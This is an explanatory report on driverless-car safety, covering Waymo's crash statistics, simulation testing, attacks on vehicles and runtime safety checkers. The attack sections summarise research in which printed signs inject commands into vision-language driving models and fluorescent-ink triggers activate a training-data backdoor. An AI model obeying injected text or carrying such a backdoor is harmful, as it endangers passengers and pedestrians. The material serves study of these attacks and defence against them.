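In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark used. Waymo compares its injury-crash rate there, 0.67 per million miles, with a human rate of 6.71, and reports a reduction of 90%. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at 1.27. Adjusting that for unreported crashes gives about 1.9, which would make Waymo's reduction about 64%. The two studies cover different years, but most of the gap probably arises because Waymo weights the human rate towards the busiest districts, while the IIHS study uses the whole urban area. The weighting makes sense because Waymo's cars drive in those districts, but it makes the size of the reduction, though probably not its existence, depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

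The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in crashes in which an airbag deploys, for which it makes no such allowance.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a crash can hurt fewer people when nobody is in the car. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Empty cars cannot account for the whole reduction, since Waymo's injury count includes people outside the car, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

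A more basic objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that a machine should have to match a careful driver. Waymo does compare its cars with an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The ordinary average is still the right benchmark for estimating whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it does not settle how well a machine ought to drive.

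The results also apply only to the places and roads studied. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparisons exclude freeways, so they don't cover the closed lanes that led California to ban the cars from those roads in November 2026.

### Fleets without published mileage

The only national source on crashes involving companies other than Waymo is NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes that happen while their automation is engaged or within 30 seconds after it disengages, but it does not require them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while other companies release little or nothing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can therefore tell how often those companies'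 vehicles crash.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police. That would be more than twice the human rate if its cars had driven one million miles, but only about a quarter of the human rate if they had driven ten million.

Even with mileage data, researchers would need to know what happened in each crash. Until June 2025 the order covered very minor contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes they examined too slight for an ordinary driver to report. They had to read the crash descriptions to judge this, but companies had redacted parts of nearly all of them and blacked out some completely. Without a description, a researcher often cannot tell a scrape in slow traffic from a serious collision, or which vehicle hit the other.

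Tesla began its Robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and crash reports alone aren't enough to calculate its crash rate. The American reporting order doesn't cover Baidu's driverless taxis in China, so reports made under it can't be used to compare them with Waymo's.

Even a little mileage can show that one company's driverless cars crash more often than another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) calculated that cars from Cruise, which has since closed, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. The calculation was possible because Cruise reported its driverless miles to a California regulator. But it covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, which is enough to compare minor crashes but far too few to compare deaths.

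Researchers can partly work around missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that cars have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files reports. If intersection crashes make up a much smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is probably relatively good at intersections. But a fleet could have the same mix whether it crashes rarely or often, so the method cannot show which companies are safe. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separating supervised from driverless miles, and to forbid them from redacting whole descriptions.

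### Simulation and scenario tests

A simulator can put a car through more dangerous situations in a day than it would meet on the road in years, without endangering anyone. It can also repeat one situation with small changes, such as a pedestrian who steps out half a second later. In a scenario test, testers stage similar situations on a closed track with dummies and other vehicles.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used both methods to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's track. The system demonstrated only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, which they estimate is roughly a thousand times the human rate. The tests also exposed dangerous situations that nobody had known were a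 problem for the system. A few thousand miles are enough to show that a system this weak is unfit for public roads, but the same tests can't as easily show that a good system is fit, because passing a set of scenarios is evidence only about similar situations.

Simulation can also help estimate what would have happened in a real encounter. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone, and counted any resulting collision. Its car hit the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulated collision with a driver who cut in and immediately braked. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started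 it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is a better test of the car's ability to avoid a collision, because a car that replaces the driver who started a crash can often prevent it just by not speeding or running a red light.

These results are only as reliable as the simulator and its assumptions, such as the ideal sensors in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. To test a simulator's realism, engineers can recreate a real drive and compare the two. They check whether the simulated car needs the same distance to stop on a wet road, and whether the perception software detects a simulated pedestrian at the same range as a real one. They also check whether simulated drivers react to a car braking or cutting in as drivers do in recordings of real traffic. The test is stronger if the engineers make their predictions before the real drive, since they could otherwise adjust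 the simulator until it fits the recordings.

Engineers can compare the minor-collision rate a simulator predicts for a new release with the rate later recorded on the road. To check a predicted death rate, they would first need to record enough deaths, or enough miles without any, to estimate the real rate. Simulation greatly reduces the driving needed to find faults, but claims about very rare events still depend on assumptions that only a very large number of real miles could test.

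### A good average and a careless act

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a low average crash rate would not be enough even if everyone agreed on the figures. A person who drives past a stopped school bus is careless towards the children getting off it, and an excellent driving record would not excuse that in court. Koopman thinks a company whose car does the same owes those children the same care. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A fleet could halve road deaths by protecting people in cars, yet kill more pedestrians than human drivers do.

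The main reply is that people also die in crashes while safer cars are delayed. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers against waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier release prevented more harm. If the fleet already prevents many serious injuries, taking it off the road over a fault that has injured no one could do more harm than the fault.

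This is a good argument against demanding perfection before any release, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place. In the school-bus recall, Waymo could change how its cars behaved around buses without taking the whole fleet off the road. The decision is harder when a fix takes months and the only safe alternative is to stop driving in some places. Even then, the company has to weigh the danger of that particular behaviour, which a low overall crash rate does not measure.

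Waymo and the IIHS researchers accept part of Koopman's point. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable. For that it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

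### Faults that an average can hide

A very good average can hide a serious new fault. Suppose one of Waymo's software releases had contained an error that caused a serious-injury crash once every 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, it would have added five or six such crashes to the three that Waymo's figures imply. The fleet's rate of serious-injury crashes would have nearly tripled, but Waymo could still have reported a reduction of about 85%. Cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone did not affect the crash rate.

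Researchers can calculate a crash rate only after the cars have driven the miles, and the rate is an average over all of them. A reasonableness check works on one command at a time. It can stop a car from pulling away while a bus's red lights are flashing, even if the faulty software has been in use for only an hour and has never caused a crash. But a poorly designed check could cause crashes by braking for no reason, and engineers still need road statistics to find out how often that happens.

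The 3/N calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, but an attacker can create a situation that the fleet has never encountered.

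## How can attackers cause harmful control actions?

A driverless car has to take in light, radio signals and road signs from its surroundings, whoever produced them. An attacker can therefore change how it moves without breaking into any of its computers, for example by aiming a laser at its lidar or putting up a sign. Attackers can also break in through the car's entertainment system, the carmaker's servers or the training data for its neural networks. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on most parts of the control loop, but some came much closer than others to making a real car do something dangerous.

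### False signals to the sensors

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. An attacker who aims a stronger laser at it may make it record echoes from objects that aren't there or miss echoes from real ones. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and fired a laser at it. At 60 km/h, the software that finds objects in the lidar data missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately, so one that relied on this lidar alone could not have stopped in time for a person in its lane.

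The researchers tested whether driving software would hit an object it couldn't detect by putting Autoware, an open-source driving system, in control of a small test vehicle. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h, a low speed chosen to avoid damage. The researchers also created a false wall, which made the vehicle stop on an empty road for as long as the attack lasted.

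The road was flat and straight, and the researchers knew the height of the lidar. Newer lidars are also harder to fool. Many vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents attackers from creating the false wall, and some give their pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint. Against a lidar with fingerprinting, a modified attack hid the pedestrian completely at 40 metres and beyond when the car was travelling at 60 km/h. At 20 to 30 metres it succeeded only half the time, which is about as often as the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

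Lasers can also mislead a car about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that in tests on real ground vehicles, false laser pulses caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three localisation programs tested. Other attacks need no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which disrupted object detection in the Autoware driving software and led to dangerous driving.

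Attackers can also mislead radar software with patches and use transmitters to imitate satellite signals, according to *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who sends false satellite signals can usually control the car's estimated position only to within metres, and most driverless cars combine satellite positioning with other sensors.

### Altered signs on production cars

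The stickered stop sign described earlier fooled a research system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether similar stickers could prevent cars that people can buy from recognising signs. They drove four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands at 5 mph towards stickered stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park.

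The researchers couldn't inspect the carmakers' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars. In the original studies, this approach had fooled other research models about half the time. On the production cars, the attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car. It worked in all three runs for the other two, both of which affected the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, but that average understates the risk for people who drive that car. The tests recorded only whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they don't show that a driverless car would run through a junction.

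Three of the four cars also remembered signs, which the researchers hadn't expected. Once these cars had recognised a sign, they kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if someone had hidden it for a full minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed every time the car could read it, while an attacker who plants a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car gets ten independent chances to read a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time. The chance of hiding a real sign is p^10, and the chance of planting a false one is 1 − (1 − p)^10. If p is 0.5, these chances are about 0.1% and 99.9%. Readings taken a few metres apart are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

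Wang and colleagues think this memory may be a major reason the stickers did so badly. It can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the only car the stickers fooled had it.

### Text that a driving model follows

A vision-language model can read a sign it has never seen before, which is useful near roadworks. But the model receives the words on a sign with the rest of the scene, and it may treat them as an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

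*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a printed sign could change an AI model's driving command. The tests used DriveLM, in which a model answers a series of questions about a road scene before it chooses an action. With GPT-4o, the signs produced the intended command in about 82% of road images that were not used to design the signs, compared with 2% when there was no sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 33% to 51%. InternVL's lower figure may not mean that it is safer. The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to mislead partly because it reads text better.

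The researchers then printed the signs and placed them near a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o gave the command to go forward 88% of the time when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one case GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

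These were general-purpose models without driving-specific training, and the attackers knew the models' system instructions. The percentages for the robotic car also count commands, not collisions. In a separate drone simulation, where the model's choice controlled the flight, a sign saying that a roof was safe diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A car like Waymo's, in which the vision-language model only supplies hints to faster networks and a separate layer checks the trajectory, would probably be harder to hijack with a sign, but Burbano and colleagues did not test one.

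### The network inside the car

The controllers for a car's brakes, steering and engine exchange messages over internal networks. Traditionally these messages carried no proof of which device had sent them, so an attacker who got onto the right network could imitate any device on it. In 2015 researchers sent commands to the steering, throttle and brakes of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

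Poor filtering of messages between a car's internal networks also contributed to a later attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Researchers from the security firm PCAutomotive combined it with a long list of other flaws to control the car's steering and braking remotely, according to Jeffrey in *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*. The attack required someone in the car to open the connection settings. PCAutomotive reported the flaws to Nissan before presenting the attack at the Black Hat Asia conference, so that Nissan could update the software.

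Jeffrey thinks the danger is fairly low, partly because an attacker who cannot see the road could do little except cause "random harm". I don't find that reassuring, since a sudden turn of the wheel on a motorway could kill people even if the attacker couldn't see the road.

Many break-ins don't lead to harmful control actions. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* describes how researchers got into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth, recorded conversations, tracked the car and operated its heating, wipers and sunroof. Volkswagen said customers' safety had never been at risk. An attacker would have to stay within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting the connection. Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending out a fix.

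### Remote services, updates and training data

An attack on a carmaker's servers can reach far more cars than an attack on one vehicle. In early 2026, the researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry got into the login systems of two carmakers. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that they could unlock and start any of the companies' connected cars in several parts of the world. Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password* adds that the carmakers had left a default password unchanged and fixed the problem about two hours after the researchers reported it. According to Sada El-Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*, an Egyptian news report, the researchers could not steer, brake or accelerate a car while someone was driving it.

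Remote staff can influence a driverless car more than an owner's phone app can. In Austin, a remote worker's mistaken answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. An attacker who took over a worker's account could deliberately give the same answer to many cars.

An attacker who controlled the update system could even replace the driving software. The security company VicOne wrote in *Shifting Gears for 2025* that threats through suppliers had "yet to materialize into large-scale incidents". VicOne sells protection against such threats, so it has little reason to play them down. The same worry about suppliers led the United States to restrict Chinese and Russian software in connected cars.

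Tampering with the training data is the slowest method of attack and perhaps the hardest to detect. The attacker adds examples that teach the network to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, which is called a backdoor. In *FIGhost* (2025), the trigger is fluorescent ink on a traffic sign. One of the systems tested, a modified vision-language model, correctly explained a speed-limit sign without the ink, but when the ink was present it answered that there was no sign and that the car should carry on as before. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because testers would have no reason to put the ink on their signs. But the attacker needs access to the training data or the model, and the ink has to be on the sign when the car passes.

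### Research attacks and real crime

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research hacking a moving car and taking over its steering or brakes. Criminals attack carmakers and their customers mostly for data and money. Upstream (2026), which sells vehicle security, counted 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025. About two-thirds came through cloud services and the cars' remote connections, 68% led to data breaches and 34% disrupted a service or business. The closest to a harmful control action was probably a mid-2025 attack that WardsAuto describes, in which criminals used a companion app to lock owners out of their cars and disable the ignition, then demanded a ransom.

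CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) reports that Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg studied 413 software vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024. They found that the share in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade.

Many of the sensor attacks may also be harder to carry out than the papers suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several kinds of sensor. In such a system, the camera may still detect an object that disappears from the lidar data. Many attacks must also work over many consecutive readings, because object-tracking software ignores brief errors.

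The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker can take a sign down after a crash, and investigators may then conclude that the perception software made a mistake. The number of past attacks is also a poor guide to how bad one attack could be. If an attacker sent a dangerous command to all 3,871 cars in Waymo's June recall and 1% of them had a serious crash, there would be about 39 serious crashes within seconds, compared with about three in all the driverless miles that Waymo has reported. Such an attack could be very unlikely in any given year and still account for much of the total risk.

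### What each defence can prove

Carmakers can protect internal messages with authentication. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A matching code shows that the message came from something that holds the key and that nobody has changed it since, while the counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. However, an attacker who has taken over the brake controller can still authenticate false messages with the controller's own key.

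Separate networks limit how far a break-in can spread. A gateway between the entertainment system and the steering might pass the car's speed to the navigation screen but block all messages in the other direction. This was one of the defences that failed in the Nissan Leaf.

The manufacturer signs each software update with a private key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the update. An attacker who takes over the download server then can't install altered software, provided that the signing key is kept somewhere else. Signatures don't protect against a backdoor in the training data, because the manufacturer itself will sign the corrupted network.

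A vehicle cannot require a digital signature from a pedestrian or a road sign, so defences against false signals rely mainly on comparing sensors that work in different ways. For example, a laser that hides a person from the lidar has no effect on radar. Comparing sensors makes attacks harder, but *Beyond Crash* (2026) notes that researchers have altered camera and lidar data together so that the errors match, and have shaped false lidar data to fit what the camera shows.

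Cars that share sensor data need a check beyond signatures, because a signature can prove which car sent a message, but the attacker may own that car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested such an attack in the CARLA driving simulator. False data that made a neighbouring car appear to be in the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases and cut the victim's speed by about half within a second. False data that made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before a collision.

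PoseGuard, a defence developed by the same researchers, detected the attack in all 22 runs. This result is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a system that misses about one attack in eight. It also doesn't show how often PoseGuard would reject honest data.

### A sudden jump and a slow drift

If a car's satellite receiver reports that the car has moved 50 metres in 0.1 seconds, which would mean a speed of 1,800 km/h, a reasonableness check can reject the reading. The check requires the distance between two readings to be no more than v × t + e, where v is the highest speed the car could reach, t is the time between readings and e is the normal error of the receiver. With v at 60 metres per second and e at 3 metres, the limit over 0.1 seconds is 9 metres.

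Now suppose an attacker shifts the reported position sideways by 5 centimetres a second. Each reading moves by an extra 5 millimetres, which is far below the limit, but after a minute the position is wrong by 3 metres, almost the width of a lane. Comparing it with the wheel sensors might not reveal the drift. If the position they give is uncertain by 1% of the distance travelled, it could be 8 metres out after a minute at 50 km/h, so a 3-metre disagreement could be ordinary sensor error. A camera that measures the distance to the lane markings would probably expose the drift much sooner.

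Combining sensors also limits the damage, as long as the other sensors are working well. Localisation software usually weights each source in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the lidar is accurate to 0.1 metres and the satellite receiver to 1 metre, the satellite reading gets a weight of 1/101, and a false shift of 5 metres in that reading moves the combined estimate by about 5 centimetres. But if the lidar's error rises to 1 metre, for example on a road with few landmarks, the two get equal weight and the estimate moves by 2.5 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker waits until the satellite signal can override better sensors. The attack made the positioning error large enough to take a car off the road.

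A check will also miss an attack if it uses the same false data as the planner. If a laser removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the planner will propose to keep going, and a checker that relies on the same lidar will approve the command. A checker with radar data might catch the error. In the experiment with the robotic car, by contrast, the model had already reported the obstacle, so a check could have compared that report with the command to go forward.

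### Working through one threat

Carmakers cannot defend equally well against every threat. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, sets out a method called threat analysis and risk assessment for deciding which threats to treat first. Carmakers also use this method to help show that they meet UN Regulation 155. The example here is the attack on the Leaf, with illustrative ratings that do not come from Nissan.

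The analysts first identify something to protect, such as the integrity of steering commands. They then describe the harm if it failed (the car swerves into oncoming traffic) and the threat that could cause the failure (an attacker forges a steering command through the entertainment system). They rate the harm's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. A swerve into traffic could kill people, so its safety impact is severe.

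They then list the steps of the attack and rate its feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. One of the standard's methods for rating feasibility uses five factors.

| Factor | Assessment | Effect on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Probably months to find and combine the flaws | Lower |
| Expertise | Specialists in vehicle software and networks | Lower |
| Knowledge of the car | Attackers can buy one and take it apart | Higher |
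| Opportunity | The attacker has to be nearby, and someone in the car has to open the settings | Lower |
| Equipment | A computer and fairly ordinary radio equipment | Higher |

Overall, the analysts might rate the feasibility as low. Each carmaker decides how to combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and a severe impact with low feasibility might give a 3. The carmaker can treat the risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by removing the connection between the two systems, or reduce it by fixing the flaws, filtering messages at the gateway and authenticating steering commands. It can also share the risk with a supplier or an insurer, which pays for the harm without preventing it, or retain the risk and record why. Reducing the risk is the sensible choice here. The impact would still be severe, but if the feasibility fell to very low, the risk value might drop to 2.

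These ratings go out of date. The first team may need months to find the flaws, but once someone publishes working instructions, others could repeat the attack in an afternoon. The analysts would then have to raise the feasibility to high and the risk to 5 for every car without the fix. Feasibility is also a judgement about effort, not a probability, so two competent teams may disagree about it. The safety rating depends on how badly a person could be hurt, so an attack on one car can get the same rating as an attack on ten thousand unless the carmaker accounts for scale separately.

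### When a security measure makes the car less safe

Suppose the brake controller receives a command to brake hard, but the authentication code is wrong. An attacker may have forged the command, or the sender may have just restarted and its counter may be out of step. In the second case, there may be a real pedestrian ahead, and the car could hit them if the controller blocks the command. But if the controller accepts commands with bad codes, anyone who gets onto the network can make the car brake violently on a motorway.

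One compromise is to start braking gently while another sensor checks for an obstacle, and to brake hard only if it finds one. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly three metres for every 0.2 seconds of checking. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows how dangerous waiting can be. Engineers can also give emergency braking a second, separate path to the brakes, so that one bad code doesn't alone determine whether the car brakes.

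Warnings in the scene create a similar problem. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited street photographs and gave them to a vision-language model that had been told to drive ahead. The model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, but it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. A filter that removed all text would have prevented the wrong turn, but it would also have guaranteed that the model missed the road closure. The researchers' defence tries to identify which text is relevant to driving. It correctly dismissed the billboard, but a mistake could make the car ignore a real warning.

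Sato and colleagues explain that a more secure pattern for a lidar's fingerprint would need more pulses, and the extra laser power could harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer divided the same power among more pulses, the lidar would have a shorter range.

Attackers can also exploit a car's safety responses. The false wall made the test vehicle stop for as long as the laser was on, and Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which objects placed near the road make a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. Stopping the car whenever its sensors disagree would protect a pedestrian whom the lidar had missed, but it would also let anyone who could disturb one sensor stop the car in the middle of a motorway.

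## How does an independent check on control actions work?

The simplest reasonableness checks compare one number with another, and ordinary cars run many of them.

A range test rejects physically impossible values. If a car's front wheels can turn 40 degrees each way, a command to turn them 70 degrees must be an error. A rate-of-change test compares a value with the previous one. If a car's reported speed falls from 50 km/h to zero in a hundredth of a second, that would require braking at about 140 g, while tyres on a dry road can manage about 1 g. Redundant sources, such as two position sensors on one accelerator pedal, should agree. The car's measured response should also match the command. If the software orders hard braking and the car barely slows, the road may be icy or the brakes may have failed. Either way, a plan that relies on hard braking is wrong.

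*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) describes tests of agreement on a driverless golf cart. A neural network looked for people and vehicles, while a lidar and a stereo camera each measured the distance to whatever was ahead. The distance sensors should return a plausible distance if the network detects an object, and none if it detects nothing. A disagreement between two sources doesn't show which is wrong. A third distance sensor would have allowed a majority vote, but the cart had only two, so its designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera to check it.

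The cart also showed that a check can easily overreact. In the laboratory, its software sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. A single such reading made the cart brake to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the cart react only after several brake signals in a row, which would prevent many needless stops but also delay necessary ones.

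### From acceptance tests to engine control

*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes how to build such tests into a program so that it can recover from mistakes in its own design as well as from hardware faults. The method, called the recovery block, begins by saving the program's current state. The program then runs the main version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. For a routine that plans a route, the test might require the route to start at the car's position and use only roads that connect. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs a differently written version of the routine. The block fails only if no version passes.

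A rival method, N-version software, runs several versions of a program and uses a general-purpose algorithm to look for agreement among their outputs. Avižienis, who worked on this method, says the main difference is that an acceptance test has to be specific to each task. That means more work for the programmer, but the test can catch an error that every version makes, as long as it doesn't rest on the same mistake.

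A check on a physical movement has to work before the movement begins, or early enough for another action to prevent the harm. If a car has already accelerated into a junction, restoring its software to a saved state won't move the car back out.

German carmakers faced this problem when electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, because a software error could then make a car accelerate by itself. They responded by monitoring the engine's torque, or turning force, at three levels. Carmakers have used this approach since the 1990s (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016, *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*). Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen found that their monitoring systems were almost the same and agreed on a standard design called E-Gas, according to an engineering blog, *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019).

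The chip maker Texas Instruments describes what each level does. Level 1 performs the main function, which in an engine means calculating how much torque to produce. Level 2 uses selected measurements to check level 1. Level 3 is a separate device that checks whether the computer running the other levels is working properly. It might send the computer test questions at regular intervals and cut the engine's power if the answers are wrong or late.

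Level 2 has a narrow task. Another blog, *E GAS Monitoring Concept*, quotes requirements that it must detect excessive torque or unintended acceleration, and that the engine controller must then switch to a safe state. Suppose a driver is barely touching the pedal when an error in level 1 produces a demand for full torque. Level 2 roughly calculates the most torque that the pedal position could justify. Because the demand is far higher, the controller limits the engine's power, even though level 2 can't identify the cause of the error.

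Texas Instruments (2023) says engineers can use the same design for other machines if it suits those machines' timing and environment. The design works well for engines because the driver's intention is expressed as one number, the pedal position, which level 2 can easily compare with the torque. In a driverless car nobody presses the pedal, and whether the car should accelerate depends on its surroundings.

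### The doer and the checker

Engineers call the general design a doer and a checker. The doer is a complex component that proposes actions, and the checker is a simpler, separate component that accepts or rejects them. If the checker rejects an action, the car needs another one to take. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed, uses a second controller to provide it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that one controller is built for performance and may contain neural networks, while the other is conservative and uses methods that engineers can verify. Both controllers run all the time.

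The designers define a safe region, which contains every state in which nothing bad has happened. Inside it they define a smaller recovery region, from which the trusted controller can always keep the machine safe. The system has to switch to the trusted controller at the edge of the recovery region, because if it waits until the edge of the safe region, the trusted controller may not be able to keep the machine safe.

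Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h towards a stationary lorry, and the trusted controller needs 50 metres to stop from that speed (an illustrative figure). The system checks the car's movement every tenth of a second, which is about the length of control cycle that *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) suggests for safe driving.

1. The complex controller proposes to continue at the same speed, perhaps because it has not recognised the lorry.
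2. The monitor predicts the result. The car is 51 metres from the lorry and would be 49 metres away at the next check.
3. The decision logic compares 49 metres with the 50 metres that the trusted controller needs.
4. The trusted controller takes over immediately and stops the car about a metre from the lorry.

At 49 metres the car would still have been in the safe region, since it would not yet have hit anything. But the trusted controller could no longer have prevented the collision.

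This is a form of runtime assurance, which means supervising a system while it operates and switching to a trusted fallback when it is about to cross a safety limit. According to Sifakis and Harel, there is a trend towards such methods because engineers cannot list every cause of danger in advance. The decision logic in the example can switch to the fallback regardless of why the complex controller failed to brake.

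The design also lets engineers spend most of their safety effort on a small part of the system. Proving that software is correct takes an enormous amount of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of code would take at least 2,500 person-years. Proving a neural network correct is harder still, because nobody can write down exactly what it should output for every image.

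With Simplex, engineers need that level of confidence only in the trusted base, the set of parts that safety depends on. In the example, it includes the monitor, the decision logic, the trusted controller, and the sensors and brakes they use. An error in the complex controller should then be an inconvenience rather than a danger. The complex controller still has to be good, because if the trusted controller took over every few minutes, the car would be useless and might cause crashes.

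### When both fail together

A checker is useful only if it still works when the doer fails. It therefore needs its own processor and power supply, a source of data that the doer cannot corrupt, and the authority to override the doer's commands. The patent application *MONITORING CONCEPT IN A CONTROL DEVICE* (European Patent Office, 2012) describes a vehicle monitor that runs on a computer physically separate from the one it monitors.

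Separate hardware does not prevent similar mistakes in design. Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task, including a NASA-funded study and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. Using two different programs typically made failure 10 to 100 times less likely, but the reduction would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently. One explanation is that some cases are inherently difficult, so separate teams get the same ones wrong.

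An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of those errors. The rate at which both fail is

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per hour,

or once in 10 million hours. Now suppose shared blind spots raise the checker's misses to 30%. The joint rate becomes 3 in a million hours, which is 30 times higher, although the doer is no worse than before.

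Ranjbar and colleagues list a limit of one failure in 10 million hours for the second most demanding of the car industry's four safety levels, and one in a million hours for the level below. The system would just meet the stricter limit with 1% misses, but would meet neither with 30%.

The 1% in the calculation is the share of the doer's errors that the checker misses, not the share of all pedestrians or vehicles that it misses. Engineers could easily measure the second by mistake. A checker might detect 99% of pedestrians in ordinary test drives but only 70% of those the doer missed, because many of those pedestrians were in dark clothing at night or partly hidden. Engineers therefore have to test the checker on cases where the doer has failed, which are rare if the doer is good.

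Updates can also create new blind spots. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified computer-network traffic as harmless or an attack. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test items, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. Retraining a car's camera software could similarly improve its average accuracy but stop it from detecting the few objects that the lidar misses. The researchers did not observe this in a vehicle, but their result is a good reason to test the doer and the checker together after each update.

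### False alarms add up

A checker that runs continuously has many chances to make a mistake. At 10 checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe action in every million checks (another illustrative figure), it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

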